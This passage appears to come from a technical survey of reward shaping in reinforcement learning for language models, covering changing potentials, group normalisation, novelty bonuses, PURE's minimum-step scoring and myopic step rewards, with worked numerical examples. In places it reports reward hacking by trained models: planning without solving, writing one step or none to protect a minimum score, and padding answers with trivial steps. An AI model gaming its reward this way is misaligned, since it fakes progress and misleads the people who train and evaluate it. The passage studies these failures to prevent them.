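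Devlin and Kudenko showed that the agent can settle before the potential does, which some researchers had thought impossible, and ran experiments with random potentials that never settled. They also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates fails when the potential changes during training, because a starting estimate can't include later changes.

The timing rule is easy to break. Suppose γ = 1, the prompt has a potential of 0.5, and an update raises the potential of prefix A from 0.6 to 0.9 after the model has reached A. If the next reward subtracts the old value, the total is (0.6 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.6) = −0.5, the same as for every other answer. If it subtracts the new value, the total is −0.8. Answers that pass through A then receive 0.3 less than answers whose potentials did not change.

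### Do updates break the guarantee?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about a method that updates its potential during training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train agents on simulated robot tasks. A vision language model compares pairs of images, and a network learns a potential from the model's preferences. They retrain this network periodically and recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience. They state that policy invariance still holds, citing the 2012 theorem.

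*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* does not treat this as established. It distinguishes two ways to recompute a stored reward. If only the potential on arrival is updated and the old one on departure is kept, the potentials no longer cancel. Updating both gives a series of problems with fixed potentials, which is not the process in the 2012 theorem.

The answer depends on whether each state's potential has the same value when it is added to the sum as when it is subtracted. It does in Müller and Kudenko's algorithm, which stores states and rewards but no old potentials, and recomputes the whole shaping reward, γΦ(next) − Φ(current), with the updated network. The potentials along every stored path therefore cancel under the new Φ, which is zero at terminal states. The theorem for fixed potentials applies again after each update, so the optimal policies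 stay the same. The survey's remaining concern is about learning, because a critic that was accurate before an update is wrong afterwards by the change in Φ.

Keeping the old rewards would cause a different problem, because a critic combines transitions from different episodes. It might combine a step into A recorded when Φ(A) was 0.6 with a step out of A recorded when Φ(A) was 0.9. The total reward along the combined path would then be 0.3 too low, even if the potentials cancelled exactly within each original episode.

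A potential can therefore change over time so long as the values match, although Zhang and colleagues require it to stay frozen for their length estimates. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on web navigation, lists time-varying potentials among the practical variants that give up strict invariance to make learning easier. But the 2012 proof shows that changing a potential over time does not by itself break invariance.

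Language-model training can also mix versions of a potential within one group of answers. Suppose a system scores each answer as it finishes, and an update raises the prompt's potential from 0.5 to 0.7 while some answers are still running. Answers scored before the update get a total bonus of −0.5, and those scored after it get −0.7. Longer answers tend to finish later, so the update penalizes length. Setting the prompt's potential to zero in every version removes the difference, because every total is then zero.

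### Group normalisation and novelty bonuses

When an algorithm standardizes step scores within a group of answers, it is also safer for every answer's scores to total zero than to share some other total. Standardizing subtracts the group's average step score μ from every step, which penalizes each step equally when μ is positive. If two answers with 5 and 15 steps both total 1, then μ is 2/20 = 0.1 and the new totals are 0.5 and −0.5. If both total 0, then μ is 0 and neither total changes.

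The algorithm then divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, so their weight varies from group to group. If the scores barely differ, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the division multiplies them by 20. A weight that passed the spread test before the division may fail it afterwards.

Novelty bonuses change with the model's experience and usually shrink as behaviour becomes familiar. They don't generally cancel within one answer, so at any given moment they can favour an unusual wrong answer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for bonuses that are differences of a potential defined over the whole training history. If that potential never falls and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become too small to matter, and the shaped policy comes as close to optimal as desired.

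For example, suppose a model earns a bonus of 0.1 the first time it uses each solution method, and there are 50 methods. The bonuses can total at most 5 over the entire training run, so after enough training nearly every answer earns no bonus. A bonus that continues to reward variety has no such limit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes the same distinction, noting that the results on changing potentials require explicit structure and don't cover arbitrary time-varying bonuses.

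### Training that doesn't add up the rewards

The equal-totals theorem assumes that training maximizes the sum of the rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with two steps whose rewards add up to 1.

| Answer | First step | Second step | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

If training adds the rewards, all three answers are optimal. If it maximizes the lowest step reward, only D is optimal. If it weights each step's learning by that step's reward alone, the choice at the prompt depends only on the first column, so the model learns to write E.

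An outcome reward doesn't fully restore the protection. Suppose C is the only correct answer and earns an additional 1, and let w be the weight on the step rewards. With the sum, C is optimal at any w. With the lowest reward, D overtakes C above w = 10, where 1 + 0.4w = 0.5w. With single-step weights, E overtakes C above about w = 3.3, where 1 + 0.4w = 0.7w.

### Crediting the weakest step

*Stop Summation* proposes training on the lowest score because developers often use process reward models that way after training. They sample many answers and select the one whose weakest step scores highest. In the paper's method, PURE, the worst step and every step before it have the worst score as their return. Steps after it have a return of 0. To implement this, PURE replaces each score r_i by

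r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

and then computes the reward-to-go as usual. Here T is a temperature, and as it approaches zero only the worst step keeps its reward.

This still gives a total bonus B(y), equal to the lowest score instead of the sum. Like the average, it varies by at most 1 if the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the same weights are safe.

The paper shows the difference on one answer with three planning steps followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. With summed rewards and no baseline, the learning weight is 2.54 for the first planning step and −1.07 for the first mistake. Planning becomes more likely and the faulty working less likely, and the model learns to plan without solving the problem. With PURE at T = 1, the two weights are −0.14 and −0.32. Every step becomes less likely, with the largest reduction for the first mistake.

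The main experiments used three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and a process reward model trained on human labels for individual steps. When training used only process scores, summing the rewards made it collapse at the start. PURE needed only about 30% as many training steps as training on verified outcomes to reach comparable accuracy. Adding 10% verifiable rewards produced the best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 82.5% on the AMC 2023 competition problems and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

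Scoring an answer by its lowest step score has its own loophole. Another step can lower the score but never raise it, so a model can protect its score by writing very little. *Stop Summation* lists answers with one step or none among its observed failures, and Tiwari and colleagues' run with this scoring ended the same way.

How much padding raises PURE's total also depends on the temperature T. If an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gains five trivial steps that score 0.9 each, the total rises from 0.48 to 0.71 at T = 1 but stays at about 0.10 at T = 0.1.

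But a low temperature can reverse the credit for steps with positive scores. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second could score 0.6 or 0.4. The objective is higher with 0.6, which keeps the minimum at 0.5. But as T approaches zero, the second step's return approaches 0 if it scores 0.6, because the worst step is already past, and 0.4 if it scores 0.4. At T = 1 the returns are in the correct order, at 0.29 and 0.21. The reversal affects only choices among steps that the process reward model rates as sound, because a mistake with a negative score gets a negative return when it becomes the new worst step.

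### Step scores with no future terms

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested what happens when training ignores later step scores. Their agent must identify a hidden target and can answer at any time. Before answering, it can call tools that give unreliable evidence, but each call carries a penalty. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. A verifier scores each call by how much it seems to help immediately.

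They kept these scores fixed and varied how much of the later scores counted towards the current step. When later scores counted in full, the expected process return equalled the expected outcome return up to a constant, so both had the same optimal actions. When later scores didn't count at all, the trained model behaved most like a rule that looks only one call ahead.

The models switched from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the best policy when the share of later scores reached a value between 0.5 and 0.7. On the test histories, the objective stopped favouring wrong actions at a share between 0.9 and 0.95. The switch came entirely from how training combined the scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the task in ordinary language, also learned the one-step rule from one-step rewards and a policy close to the best one from outcome rewards. In all these tests, the model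 was given the reliability of each tool, which an agent on the open web would not know.

A step score can serve on its own as a learning weight if it already accounts for the step's effect on what follows. Let V(h) be the probability that the current policy finishes correctly from prefix h. The average of V(next) − V(current) is the step's advantage, the amount by which taking the step changes the chance of success, and it is a correct weight for a policy gradient. *PGPO* uses differences between its estimated potentials as an advantage signal, and the extra term in Tran and colleagues' TEMPO has the same form.

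A frozen estimate loses this property as the model learns. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after looking up a formula and 50% of the time after guessing, so guessing deserves the higher weight at first. If the model later learns to use the formula and succeeds 90% of the time, an updated V is higher after looking it up, while the frozen V is still higher after guessing. Adding the differences from later steps, with the true outcome as the final value, would cancel the frozen estimates in between and leave R(y) − V(x) for every answer.
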